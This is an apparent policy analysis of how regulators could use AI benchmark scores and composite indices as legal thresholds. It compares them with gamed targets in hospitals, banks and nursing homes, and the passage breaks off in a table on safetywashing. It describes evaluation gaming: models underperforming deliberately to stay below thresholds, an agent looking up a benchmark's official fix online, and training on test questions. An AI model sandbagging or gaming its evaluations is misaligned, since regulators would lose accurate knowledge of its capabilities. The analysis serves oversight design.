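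As a reasonable compromise, the regulator could publish the skills the test covers, the scoring rules, the pass mark and some sample questions, and keep only the current questions secret, releasing them after use. A developer that failed could ask an independent expert, sworn to secrecy, to review the questions its model got wrong.

This would still let developers train for the listed skills and neglect everything else. Issues in Science and Technology recommends sunset clauses, under which a test lapses unless someone shows that it still measures what it should. The law would then have to specify what happens if a test lapses before its replacement is ready, or developers might have no test to pass.

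### Outside testers with deep access

Outsiders can detect more gaming if they see the training data, the results for earlier versions and a full record of what the model did during the test. In the Northwestern study, one agent with access to the web found the official repair within its first four actions, and later cited the page it came from. Judged by its score alone, the agent would have succeeded. Epoch AI prevents such shortcuts by cutting the model off from the internet and deleting the parts of the project's history that contain the answer.

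Testing with deep access takes time and rare skills, and each additional person who can reach a model or its training data increases the risk of a leak. Outside testers may also keep quiet about problems for fear of losing access.

Independent testers can also underestimate a model's abilities. In the Northwestern study, a hidden background check made an agent's commands stall, which looked like a failure of the model. A developer hoping to stay under a trigger would have no reason to point out such a mistake. The law could require developers to give testers their best tools and highest internal scores, and to explain any large difference between those scores and the testers' results. This would not help if the developer had never tried very hard to bring out the model's abilities either.

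### Checks after release

A regulator can retest a model after release to confirm that the public has the version that passed. Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that the version ranked on the Arena, a commercial ranking, was the one customers could use.

Checks after release can also show whether a test measured anything useful. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of the software behind SWE-bench Verified reviewed AI repairs for 95 of its tasks and would have rejected many that passed the test. A regulator could use such reviews to decide when to replace a test, but the reviews take a lot of skilled labour, and checking how people use a model raises privacy questions.

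Monitoring AI systems after release is still immature, and it comes too late to prevent irreversible harm. According to Issues in Science and Technology, a March 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that such monitoring lags far behind testing before release.

### Penalties for misreporting

A penalty works only if the law specifies what an honest report contains. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every ranking should have an audit trail that lists the errors auditors found in the test, the hidden requirements and the checks for leaked answers, and gives a second score on any cleaner set of questions. A law could also require companies to register each official test before running it and to report every result. An auditor could then use a company's own records to prove that it had left 26 of 27 versions out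 of its report.

The main drawback of requiring companies to publish every bad result is that they may test less. Less safety testing would be a serious loss, because developers often use these tests to find problems they can still fix. The law could let companies keep early results private as long as auditors could see them.

Penalties for misreporting don't apply to a company that truthfully reports a misleading score. A developer could disclose every run of a model whose training data included the test questions and break no rule. A developer could also miscount its runs by accident, so the largest fines should probably require proof that it meant to mislead.

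### Rules against training on test material

A law could forbid developers to train on test questions and require them to check their training data for those questions. OpenAI recommends that people who publish tests protect the files with passwords and add canary strings, which are unique pieces of text that developers can search for and filter out. These steps take little effort, but filtering misses translations, discussions and other copies that don't contain the string.

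Test material is also hard to define when the questions come from public sources. The 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified are useful training data for any model that writes software, so banning all of them would make models worse. GPT-5.2 may have solved one task because its training included the project's release notes, which a good human programmer would also have read. The Northwestern researchers likewise considered it reasonable for an agent to search a project's history for earlier fixes.

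The largest gap in a rule against training on test questions is that developers can still train on similar ones. Developers teach models to program by giving them programming problems, so a broader rule against everything resembling the test would ban teaching the skill. The narrower rule is easiest to enforce when the regulator wrote the questions itself and never published them, because any copy in a company's training data would then be evidence of a leak.

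## How a composite score is built and used as a legal threshold

A regulator may receive dozens of test scores for one model but usually has to make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a law on the most advanced models should cover it. The answer isn't obvious if the model does very well in science, fairly well in maths and badly at programming. A composite score combines these results into one number that the regulator can compare with a single threshold.

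A composite has advantages besides simplicity. If four tests each have a standard error of 4 points and the errors are independent, their average has a standard error of 2. A developer who trains on one test also gains less when that test is a quarter of the score. Epoch AI notes that tests tend to become too easy within one to three years, so a law tied to a single test would soon need amending. With a composite, a regulator can replace an outdated test and keep the same scale.

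### Scaling and weighting the tests

The regulator first has to choose the tests, and a skill that none of them covers can't affect the score. The results then need a common scale, because 10 points may be a small gain on one test and a large one on another. In *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) reject simple averages across tests, partly because some tests are harder than others. Tests also differ in how many questions a model can get right by guessing.

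A common remedy is to compare each result with those of other models:

*z* = (*x* − *m*)/*s*

Here *x* is the model's score, and *m* and *s* are the average and standard deviation of the scores of all the models in the comparison. If the average is 60% and the standard deviation is 10 points, a score of 75% becomes 1.5. On a harder test with an average of 30% and a standard deviation of 20 points, a score of 60% also becomes 1.5.

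The regulator can set the weights by judgement or derive them from the data with principal component analysis. For this, an analyst collects many models' scaled scores on *n* tests and looks for the weighted sum that spreads the models as far apart as possible:

Score = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*z*ₙ

The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise the analyst could increase the spread just by making every weight larger. The weighted sum with the largest spread under this constraint is the first principal component. If models that do well on one test mostly do well on the others, its weights are positive and similar, and it looks like a measure of general ability. The second principal component is the weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible.

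The weights in the first component depend on how the scores vary together, not on how much each skill matters. Suppose scores on three tests of ordinary skills rise and fall together, while scores on a virus-making test are unrelated to them. The virus test then has zero weight, even if the virus could kill many people.

### A composite for the EU's AI Act

The AI Act's rules on systemic risk apply to general-purpose models with "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* includes benchmarks among the tools for evaluating these capabilities. The Act presumes that models trained with more computing power than its threshold have them, but a model trained with less could also qualify based on a benchmark score. The Commission can add benchmarks by delegated act, without a new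 law.

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) explains how to build a composite score. The Commission's Joint Research Centre published it in October 2025, with a note that it doesn't represent the Commission's position.

Hobbhahn and colleagues want tests that are well known, general, public, cheap to run and not yet too easy. As a rough guide, a test should cost at most $1,000 to run and take one skilled person at most three days. A test counts as too easy once the three best models score within 1 percentage point of the maximum. This lenient rule would keep HumanEval, a set of programming exercises on which the three best models in their data scored 97%, 95% and 94%, although they suspect that it no longer distinguishes between the leading models.

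They suggest six tests. Two involve longer programming or machine-learning tasks, including a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI abandoned a few months later. For a worked example, they ran the other four on 33 models and derived the weights by principal component analysis. The formula subtracts 5.25 from the weighted sum, so that an average model scores zero. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the calculation is:

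| Test | Content | Weight | GPT-4o's score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions with ten possible answers | 2.60 | 0.735 | 1.91 |
| GPQA-diamond | Science questions that can take an expert over 30 minutes | 3.27 | 0.439 | 1.44 |
| MATH-level-5 | The hardest of five levels of maths problems | 2.30 | 0.476 | 1.09 |
| HumanEval | Programming exercises | 1.98 | 0.902 | 1.79 |

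The last column adds up to 6.23, so GPT-4o scores 0.98, or 0.99 with unrounded weights. The weights differ mainly because each includes division by its test's standard deviation. Without that division, each test contributes between 23% and 26% of the total.

Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o's score as the threshold. They call this choice arbitrary and leave the actual threshold to the regulator. They add that the score of OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would have been a more realistic choice by July 2025.

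GPT-4o ranked ninth. Mistral Large ranked tenth with a score of 0.94, and three or four more correct answers on GPQA-diamond's 198 questions would have raised it to the threshold. The standard error of a single score near 42% on a test that long is about seven questions, so whether the law covers such a model could easily depend on luck.

The weights can also change which of two close models scores higher. In a simpler version of the proposal, each test is scored from 0 to 1 and the regulator may set the weights itself. With equal weights, DeepSeek-V3 averages 71.5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 71.0%. If the regulator moves 10 percentage points of weight from maths to programming, Claude scores 74.8% and DeepSeek-V3 73.7%.

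DeepSeek-R1, one of the best openly available models of early 2025, came 31st out of 33 because it kept running out of tokens before answering. In Epoch AI's own composite, it ranks well above GPT-4o. Hobbhahn and colleagues point out the error and describe the example as a proof of concept. But a developer who wanted to avoid the law could get the same result without changing its model, by testing it with too low a token limit.

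To save money, the proposal would test models in stages. A model that scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro would be exempt from further testing, and GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5 would have similar minimums. The percentages are illustrative. Only the remaining models would take all the tests and get a composite score. Staged testing makes the threshold much easier to game, because a developer would have to lower a model's score on only one test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 77.5% on MMLU-Pro and had a composite score of 1.78. If it had scored 64% on MMLU-Pro, it would have been exempt, even though its composite would still have been about 1.43, far above the threshold.

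### How stable the ranking is

Hobbhahn and colleagues also altered the data to see how much the ranking changed. They measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if every pair of models keeps its order and −1 if every pair reverses. With 33 models there are 528 pairs, so each value of tau corresponds to a number of reversals:

| Change to the data | Kendall's tau | Pairs that reverse, out of 528 |
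|---|---|---|
| Random errors with a standard deviation of 2.5 points | 0.97 | 9 |
| Random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points | 0.91 | 23 |
| Removing one of the four tests | 0.91 to 0.93 | 18 to 23 |
| Removing two of the four tests | 0.80 to 0.88 | 31 to 53 |

They consider this robust enough for practical use, though they also call the analysis preliminary. The overall ranking is stable, but the models range from Llama 2 to o3-mini, and most pairs are so far apart that small changes could hardly reverse their order. A legal threshold affects the few models near it, so counting how many of those cross it would be more useful.

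Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge other limits to the proposal. Nobody has fully shown how to interpret the score, and it depends on which models and tests go into it. Coding tests, for example, would be no use for judging a model's skill in biology. The first component explains 69% of the variation in their example, and the next two explain 18% and 6%. The researchers leave open whether the method is suitable for classifying models as a systemic risk, and want any policy that uses it to allow for replacing it with something better.

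### Six-monthly updates and deliberate underperformance

Because the AI Act compares each model with the most advanced ones, Hobbhahn and colleagues would revise the tests, the threshold and the testing instructions every six months. Even that may be too slow, since models' time horizons more than triple in six months at the pace METR reported in November 2026.

A threshold that rises with the frontier makes sense for identifying the most advanced models, but not dangerous ones. A model that can help someone make a virus in January could fall below the threshold by July because other models have improved, even though it can still help someone make the virus.

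Developers of models near the threshold would want low scores. Hobbhahn and colleagues rely partly on reputation to stop them from lowering their scores, since customers look at the same tests. They would also ban developers from training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score, and expect statistical checks and whistleblowers to reveal violations. If the regulator got a much better result than the developer by the same method, the regulator's result would count. They expect detailed instructions to prevent most underperformance on exam questions, but admit that underperforming would be easier on longer tasks.

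Reputation gives a company less reason to report a high score than it might seem, because the company could advertise a high score from its own setup and report a lower one from the official setup. It should therefore have to explain any large gap between the two.

### What the Commission has done

The Commission doesn't appear to have adopted any of this. Computing power is still the only numerical threshold in Article 51, according to the AI Act Service Desk's text, which includes amendments up to July 2026. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission hadn't even committed to updating that number, although tens of models were expected to exceed it within months. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany had wanted a higher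 number to reduce the burden on local companies.

A panel of 60 independent experts now advises the Commission on classifying and evaluating models, among other things (The Brussels Times, *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*). On 23 November 2026, the panel was still defining the scope of its first work on evaluations (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*).

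Composites could still influence decisions in the meantime. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a developer whose model exceeds the computing-power threshold may present evidence about the model's capabilities to show that it poses no systemic risk. A low composite score would be obvious evidence to offer, and without an official formula the developer could build the score from tests on which its model does badly.

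### The formula and the threshold

In related work for the same research centre, Burden and colleagues study how general a model must be to count as general-purpose. They measure its ability in four areas, including logical reasoning, as the difficulty level at which it succeeds half the time. They want to calibrate the levels so that, for example, about one person in 1,000 can do a level-3 task.

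The results for 15 models were combined using three kinds of average. The arithmetic mean adds up *n* scores and divides by *n*. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the *n*th root, and the harmonic mean divides *n* by the sum of 1/score. Low scores pull the geometric mean down more than the arithmetic mean, and the harmonic mean most of all.

The choice of average hardly mattered because most of the models were about equally good in every area. Under all three averages, eight models qualify with a threshold of 3.5, four with 4.0, and one with 4.5. The threshold matters much more, and it is easy to misjudge. Burden and colleagues think 4.0 fits regulators' expectations well and mention GPT-4o as a model it would include. But GPT-4o's averages are between 3.84 and 3.90, so it would narrowly miss, while a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers would qualify with 4.13.

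They also tried counting the areas in which a model reaches the threshold. Requiring it to do so in every area excludes models that fall short in only one, so they suggest that three out of four might be enough.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Both of these methods work best when every model has been tested on the same problems. Epoch AI's index can compare models that have no tests in common by using other models as links. For example, Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, scored 54% on a test of school maths problems. GPT-4 scored 92% on that test but only 1% on a test of competition problems. GPT-5 scored 87% on the competition problems. Because GPT-4 has scores on both tests, its results help to place Mistral 7B and GPT-5 on one scale.

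To do this for many tests at once, Epoch uses item response theory, which exam designers use to compare students who answered different questions. Each model has a capability *C*, and each test has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The model's expected score on the test is:

1 / (1 + *e*^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. On a test with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.22, a model with a capability of 150 should score about 90%, and one with a capability of 130 about 10%. With a slope of 0.05, the same models should score 62% and 38%. A steep test separates models near its difficulty well, but much stronger models all score close to 100% and much weaker ones close to zero. Epoch finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the results together.

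Epoch AI scales its index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, with no maximum score. A model needs results on at least four tests to get a score. One published version of the index used 1,123 results from 147 models on 39 tests.

A single number predicts these results quite well. According to Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first principal component of the data explains about half of the variation. But models with nearly the same index can differ a lot on a particular skill. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers all have index values between 136.2 and 136.5, yet solved 22%, 38% and 51% of the competition maths problems.

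The second component, which is only borderline significant, captures some of the remaining variation. Models score high on it if they are good at carrying out tasks on a computer but weaker at vision and advanced maths. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, hence the name "Claudiness".

Scores may rise together because one underlying ability improves everything, or because developers are working separately on each skill that customers want. Epoch discusses both explanations and takes Claudiness as weak evidence for the second, since Anthropic concentrated on programming and this didn't make its models exceptional at advanced maths.

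If one ability drives all the scores, a composite also predicts dangerous skills that nobody has tested. If the skills are separate, someone could train a model to help make viruses without raising its composite much. Epoch warns that a highly specialised model can have a low index despite being very capable in its field. It also publishes separate indexes for some fields, including a cybersecurity index with tests that the general index leaves out.

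Limits on how fast capabilities grow, such as those in the draft SAFE AI Act, need a scale on which equal steps mean equal gains. Epoch designed its index to have this property, so an index like it could supply that scale. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that is still true, a limit of 5 points a year would allow about one doubling a year, compared with more than three at the pace METR measured in November 2026.

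Epoch would have to change some of its methods before its score could serve as a legal threshold. It runs its own tests and uses independent rankings, but some of its data come from developers, who may publish only their best results. Every model's score can also shift slightly when Epoch adds new models or tests. This does little harm in research, but in law it could mean that one company's model crossed a threshold because another company had released a new one. A regulator would have to keep the tests and the formula unchanged between updates.

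### What an average hides

A legislature might also want a composite score for safety. Suppose a regulator tests how often two models, Cedar and Maple, refuse four kinds of dangerous requests. The regulator averages each model's four scores with equal weight, and a model passes if its average is at least 0.85.

| Model | Hacking | Viruses | Fraud | Nuclear material | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
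| Cedar | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.88 | Pass |
| Maple | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | Fail |

Cedar passes even though it helps with 40% of the dangerous requests about viruses, while Maple, which helps with only 16% of dangerous requests of any kind, fails. Someone who wants to make a virus will choose Cedar, and its excellent record on fraud doesn't reduce the help it gives with viruses.

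Changing the formula helps less than one might expect:

| Way of combining the scores | Cedar | Maple |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.880 | 0.840 |
| Geometric mean | 0.862 | 0.840 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.842 | 0.840 |
| Lowest score | 0.600 | 0.840 |

Cedar still passes with the geometric mean. With the harmonic mean it narrowly fails but still ranks above Maple. A rule requiring three of the four scores to reach 0.85 would also pass Cedar and fail Maple. Such a rule is reasonable for deciding whether a model is general-purpose, because a model with one weakness can still be useful for most things. It is less suitable for judging safeguards, because an attacker may need only one weakness.

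Different weights can reverse the ranking. If viruses count for 40% and the other three dangers for 20% each, Cedar's average falls to 0.824 and Maple's stays at 0.840. Maple scores higher whenever viruses count for more than about 36%. The people who set the weights therefore decide which model counts as safer, and each developer has a reason to lobby for more weight on the dangers on which its own model scores well.

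Averaging also affects where developers spend money. Maple's four scores add up to 3.36, and it needs 3.40 to pass. If the fraud safeguard is the cheapest to improve, Maple's developer can pass by raising that score from 0.84 to 0.88 and leaving the virus safeguard as it is.

### A minimum on every test

If the regulator required at least 0.80 on every test, Maple would pass and Cedar would fail. The developer could get Cedar to pass only by improving Cedar's virus safeguard.

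The main drawback of requiring a model to pass every test is that safe models may fail by bad luck. Suppose a safe model has a 5% chance of failing any one test. If the tests are independent, it has a 19% chance of failing at least one of four, and a 64% chance of failing at least one of 20. A single faulty test could also keep a safe model off the market. The regulator could allow retests with new questions, but this would also give unsafe models another chance to pass by luck.

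A sensible compromise is to average the tests for each danger and set a minimum score for each average. A regulator with five tests of virus safeguards could combine them into one virus score, which would reduce the effect of luck and any one faulty test. Good results on fraud would still not make up for bad results on viruses. With only four or five dangers, a safe model would have few minimums to miss by chance. The tests for each danger would have to be similar, because otherwise the average could hide a weakness in one of them.

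### Why a composite suits a trigger better than a pass mark

A composite capability score works fairly well as a trigger under Article 51, because the article concerns whether a model is among the most advanced. Current models' abilities mostly rise together, so averaging them loses less information than averaging safeguards may. Mistakes also do less harm than they would with a pass mark, and the Commission can catch dangerous models that score below the threshold by applying a computing-power criterion or designating them itself.

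The composite still shouldn't be the only trigger. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) warns that a model may fall short of the frontier in general ability and still help with cyberattacks or nuclear attacks. Vanschoren, who also worked on the composite for the EU, proposes adding tests for specific dangers and reserving the more expensive ones for models that are very capable or meant for high-risk uses. A specialised model could avoid the expensive tests, so the regulator should also run at least a cheap test for each danger on models below the capability threshold.

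A high average safety score gives little protection against people who look for a model's weakest safeguard. A model should fail the safety test if any one safeguard is inadequate, and the law should cover a model if any one of its capabilities is dangerous. If the regulator wants to publish a single number, it could publish the smallest margin by which the model clears any of its required minimums.

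## How composite scores have fared as official targets

Governments have judged hospitals, banks and nursing homes by composite scores for years. Researchers have compared some of these scores with data that the organisations didn't control, which gives an idea of how much of each improvement was real.

### Hospital star ratings in England

From 2001 to 2005, the English government rated each hospital trust (an organisation that runs one or more public hospitals) from zero to three stars every year. The rating combined about 50 measures, but a few "key targets" mattered much more than the rest. *Naming and shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) lists nine key targets for hospitals, six of them on waiting times.

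The government later extended the ratings to ambulance services, which had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within 8 minutes. A service that reached fewer than 65% in time got six penalty points, enough for zero stars however well it did on everything else. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) reports that six of the 12 hospital trusts with zero stars in 2001 lost their chief executives. At one zero-star hospital, nurses asked for changing rooms because strangers were accosting them in the street when they were in uniform. Three-star trusts got more freedom to run themselves.

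Reported waiting times in England fell sharply under star ratings. *What's measured is what matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that by March 2003 almost nobody in England had been waiting more than 12 months for a planned admission, compared with 10% of patients on the list in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. The other countries had similar health services but no star ratings. Scotland and Wales had also received large increases in funding, so money alone doesn't explain the difference.

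Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, compared how hospital waits changed in England and Scotland. They estimate that the English targets cut the average wait by 13 days and the 90th-percentile wait by 55 days. Planned admissions rose by 11% relative to Scotland, so hospitals weren't shortening waits by treating fewer people. Besley and colleagues compared England with Wales and found that the 9-month target cut the number of patients waiting 9 to 12 months by about two-thirds in a typical trust.

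Ambulance services improved mainly on the standard that was hardest to meet and could cost them their stars:

| Standard | Role in the star rating | Services meeting it, 2000–01 | Services meeting it, 2003–04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of life-threatening calls within 8 minutes | Key target | 3 of 32 | 22 of 31 |
| 95% of life-threatening calls within 14 minutes (19 in rural areas) | Key target | 19 of 32 | 21 of 31 |
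| 95% of other emergency calls within 14 minutes (19 in rural areas) | Minor measure | 13 of 32 | 11 of 31 |
| 75% of other emergency calls within 8 minutes | None | 1 of 32 | 1 of 31 |

Some of the improvement was false. Bevan and Hood cite an official inquiry's evidence that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times to under 8 minutes. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were sure of seeing them within the four hours allowed for emergency departments. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the targets didn't cover, and 25 patients lost their vision over two years.

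Patient surveys help show whether reported improvements are real. In 2004–05, hospitals reported that 96% of emergency patients had spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77% of patients said they had, up from 69% two years earlier. Patients can misremember, but their answers suggest that waits had become shorter and that the official figures exaggerated how short they were.

Propper and colleagues looked for harm to patients and found little. Death rates within 30 days of admission didn't rise relative to Scotland's, and among heart attack patients they fell by 2.1 percentage points. Hospitals manipulated their lists to some extent. When the share of patients about to exceed the limit rose by one percentage point, hospitals admitted just under 1% more patients, but they also suspended about 2% more from the list and removed about 2.5% more. Besley and colleagues found that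 hospitals initially delayed patients with short waits to treat those close to the limit. This lengthened the average wait by up to a month in the first two years, but the effect had disappeared by the fourth year.

These results are compatible with Bevan and Hood's account. Death rates don't capture harms such as blindness, and Propper and colleagues warn that they couldn't follow patients whom hospitals removed from the list. Bevan and Hood had examples of gaming but no reliable total, because nobody systematically audited the data. The targets probably shortened long waits a great deal but harmed some patients, and nobody fully measured that harm.

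The stars were much less informative about the quality of care. Bevan and Hood cite research by Rowan and colleagues, who found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its adult critical care. Still, Besley and colleagues think the minor measures, which included death rates, readmissions and inspection results, discouraged hospitals from sacrificing care to shorten waits. A law with only a waiting-time target might have done more damage.

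The government dropped the star ratings after 2005. The replacement system relied more on self-assessment and less on visits, which Bevan and Hood expected to make gaming harder to detect. They wanted regular audits of the data, random visits and some uncertainty about exactly what inspectors would check, with full publication afterwards.

### England's new league tables

England returned to composite scores in 2025, with league tables that rank NHS trusts partly by their average score across many measures. NHS England's *NHS Oversight Framework* warns that averages can mislead, citing a trust near the top whose results are so uneven that its true rank could be anywhere from 3rd to 90th. The tables also divide trusts into four groups, mostly by splitting the average scores into quarters, so a tiny change in score can move a trust near a boundary into a different group. In one three-month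 period, 32 trusts changed group for reasons other than a special rule on finances, and NHS England strongly advised people not to judge performance by such changes.

The government has nevertheless attached serious consequences to the tables. A recovery programme for trusts at the bottom can include replacing their leaders, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Health Secretary welcomes large fall in NHS dissatisfaction*. The Health Foundation's *Snakes and ladders* (2026) concludes that the tables need a simpler, more consistent design to give a meaningful picture of performance.

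Waiting lists are again hard to interpret. *NHS performance stats show tireless work of staff to improve patient outcomes*, from the independent health charity the King's Fund, points out that the list fell by a record 87,000 people between October and November 2025 without a significant rise in treatment. The government had been paying trusts to check their lists for people who no longer needed care. Removing those people is reasonable, but the King's Fund worries that hospitals also remove patients who never received a letter.

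### Banks that estimate their own risks

A bank's capital is the money from its shareholders that absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. International rules, named after the Swiss city of Basel, set a minimum ratio of capital to assets, with each asset weighted by its risk:

Capital ratio = capital / (*w*₁*L*₁ + *w*₂*L*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*L*ₙ)

Here *L* is the size of a loan and *w* its risk weight. If the minimum ratio is 8%, a loan of €1 million requires €80,000 of capital at a weight of 100% and €48,000 at a weight of 60%. The ratio is a composite score with a pass mark, and a bank can raise its score by lowering the weights.

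The first Basel rules put loans into a few broad categories, so a loan to a solid company could require as much capital as one to a struggling company. The second version, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks calculate loans' risk weights from their own estimates of how likely each borrower was to default within a year. Supervisors had to approve the models behind these estimates. Only the largest banks used this option, because it was expensive. Many of them ran more than 100 models with thousands of parameters.

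Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, used the German central bank's records of individual loans to test banks' estimates of the chance that a company would default within a year. Supervisors approved the banks' models one group of loans at a time, so for several years the same company could have loans from two banks that both estimated its chance of default, but only one bank used the estimate to set its own capital requirement.

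Banks' estimates of default rates were 22 to 29% lower for loans where the estimates affected capital requirements than for loans where they didn't, which cut the required capital by 12.5 to 17.5%. Yet banks charged similar or higher interest on the loans with lower estimates, so they seem to have known that these loans weren't safer. If supervisors had used actual default rates instead of the banks' estimates, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for the loans under the new system, an increase of 76%.

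Banks underestimated risk most where they gained most from doing so, for example when they were short of capital, which suggests that the errors weren't all honest mistakes. Banks don't seem to have falsified old estimates, since a company's estimated risk didn't change significantly when an existing loan moved to the new system. The underestimation was worse for new loans. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, because the models became less accurate once capital requirements depended on them.

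The reform achieved part of its purpose. Banks that adopted it increased their lending by about 9% relative to other banks, especially to companies with low estimated risk, as regulators had intended. But the banks also underestimated these companies' risk the most. Behn and colleagues don't assess whether the benefits of the extra lending outweighed the harm from weaker banks.

In 2017, regulators agreed that a bank's total risk-weighted assets may not fall below a floor of 72.5% of the total under the standard weights. Suppose a bank's risk-weighted assets are €100 billion under the standard weights and €50 billion under its own models. With a minimum capital ratio of 8%, the bank would need €4 billion of capital without the floor and €5.8 billion with it. The EU is phasing the floor in from 50% in 2025 to 72.5% in 2030.

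The floor limits what a bank can gain from low estimates without requiring supervisors to prove that any estimate is wrong. But it treats a bank with unusually safe loans the same as one whose models understate risk. In a brief for the Cato Institute, Behn and colleagues argue that simpler and more transparent rules would do more for financial stability than further complexity.

### What the banks' models suggest about AI evaluations

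An AI developer that runs its own evaluations is in much the same position as these banks. It knows more than the regulator and makes many small choices, such as how long to let a model reason and which version to test. Each choice may be defensible even if together they produce the score the developer wants. An investigator looking only for fraud would probably miss this.

A regulator could copy the German comparison by having two teams evaluate the same model, one working for the developer and one with no stake in the result. If the developer's team consistently reported lower scores where a high score triggers regulation and higher scores where the model must reach a pass mark, the regulator would have good evidence of bias, even without knowing which choices caused it. The regulator could also compare a developer's official estimates with what the company tells customers, much as Behn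 and colleagues compared estimates with interest rates.

A floor could work for capability scores too. If a model scored 40 points for hacking on a standard test and 20 on the developer's own tests, a floor of 72.5% would raise its official score to 29. The standard test would have to be at least roughly right, and AI regulators can't check theirs against thousands of loan defaults, as bank regulators can.

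### Nursing homes and payroll data

Since 2008, the US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency that runs public health insurance for older people, has rated nursing homes from one to five stars. The rating combines state inspections, staffing levels, and measures of residents' health such as falls and bedsores. Nursing homes report most of the health measures themselves, and until 2018 they also reported their own staffing figures.

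The agency starts with the inspection result. Very good staffing or health measures can each add one star, and very bad ones can each take one away. A home with three stars from inspectors could therefore reach five through its own reports, but a home with one star could rise only to two.

A nursing home's star rating affects how many residents it attracts. Rachel Werner, Tamara Konetzka and Daniel Polsky found in 2016 that after the ratings began, one-star homes typically lost 8% of their market share, while five-star homes gained more than 6%.

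The agency awards inspection stars by rank within each state, so they couldn't rise everywhere. The health measures had fixed cut-offs, and by early 2015 about 80% of nursing homes had four or five stars for them. When the agency raised the cut-offs, the share fell to just under half. Some homes may have earned their high scores through better care, but independent records give reason for doubt. In a 2020 paper, Prachi Sanghavi, Shengyuan Pan and Daryl Caudry used hospital bills to identify about 150,000 falls that had seriously injured residents. Nursing homes had reported only 57.5% of them.

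The staffing figures were misleading for a different reason. Homes reported their staffing for the two weeks before an inspection, so a home could report accurately and still give a false impression of the rest of the year. In 2010, Congress ordered a move to payroll data, which the agency began using in the ratings in April 2018. Kaiser Health News found that seven in ten homes had lower staffing under the new method, with an average fall of 12%. Fangli Geng, David Stevenson and David Grabowski reported in 2019 that staffing rose around inspections and dropped afterwards, and was lower at weekends. In 2022, the agency added weekend staffing and staff turnover to the rating.

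The nursing home ratings were still useful despite these problems. In a 2019 study, Portia Cornell and colleagues used the distance from where patients lived to nursing homes with different ratings to help separate the effect of a good nursing home from that of having healthier patients. Distance affects where patients go but shouldn't otherwise affect their health much. The study found that patients who went to higher-rated homes had better outcomes. Basing the rating on inspections may have kept it informative even while the self-reported parts were inflated.

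### Pressure on the organisation that compiles the score

A government can also pressure whoever calculates a score. The World Bank's Doing Business index ranked up to 190 economies by how easy their regulations made it to run a company, averaging scores on ten topics. Much of the data came from local lawyers and accountants, so governments couldn't simply report good results. But they cared a lot about the ranking, and India's government aimed to reach the top 50. In 2021, investigators from the law firm WilmerHale reported that World Bank leaders had pressed staff to improve China's position in the 2018 edition while the bank was seeking support for a capital increase. Staff changed several inputs, and China rose from 85th to 78th. Kristalina Georgieva, a senior World Bank official at the time, denied wrongdoing. The bank ended the index in 2021 and later replaced it with B-READY.

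### Safety scores that measure capability

An AI safety score may measure general capability instead of safety, even if nobody manipulates the data. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Richard Ren and colleagues, examined whether this was true of tests sold as safety measures. The researchers collected many models' results on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. As a capability score, they used the first principal component of these results, which explained about three-quarters of the variation. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety test matched their ranking on capability.

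Scores on many of the safety tests rose closely with capability. The correlation was about 0.8 for ETHICS, which tests moral judgment, and for TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. A model can fail these questions simply because it doesn't know or understand enough, so ordinary progress raises its score. Scores for bias and for resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, mostly didn't follow capability. More capable models tended to score worse on some tests, such as WMDP, which measures knowledge useful for making weapons and counts less knowledge as safer.

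Ren and colleagues use the word "safetywashing" for presenting progress in capability as progress in safety. A composite score can do this automatically. Suppose a regulator averages four safety tests and sets a pass mark of 70:

| Test | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Judging moral situations | 60 | 80 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 55 | 80 |
| Understanding misleadingly worded text | 65 | 85 |
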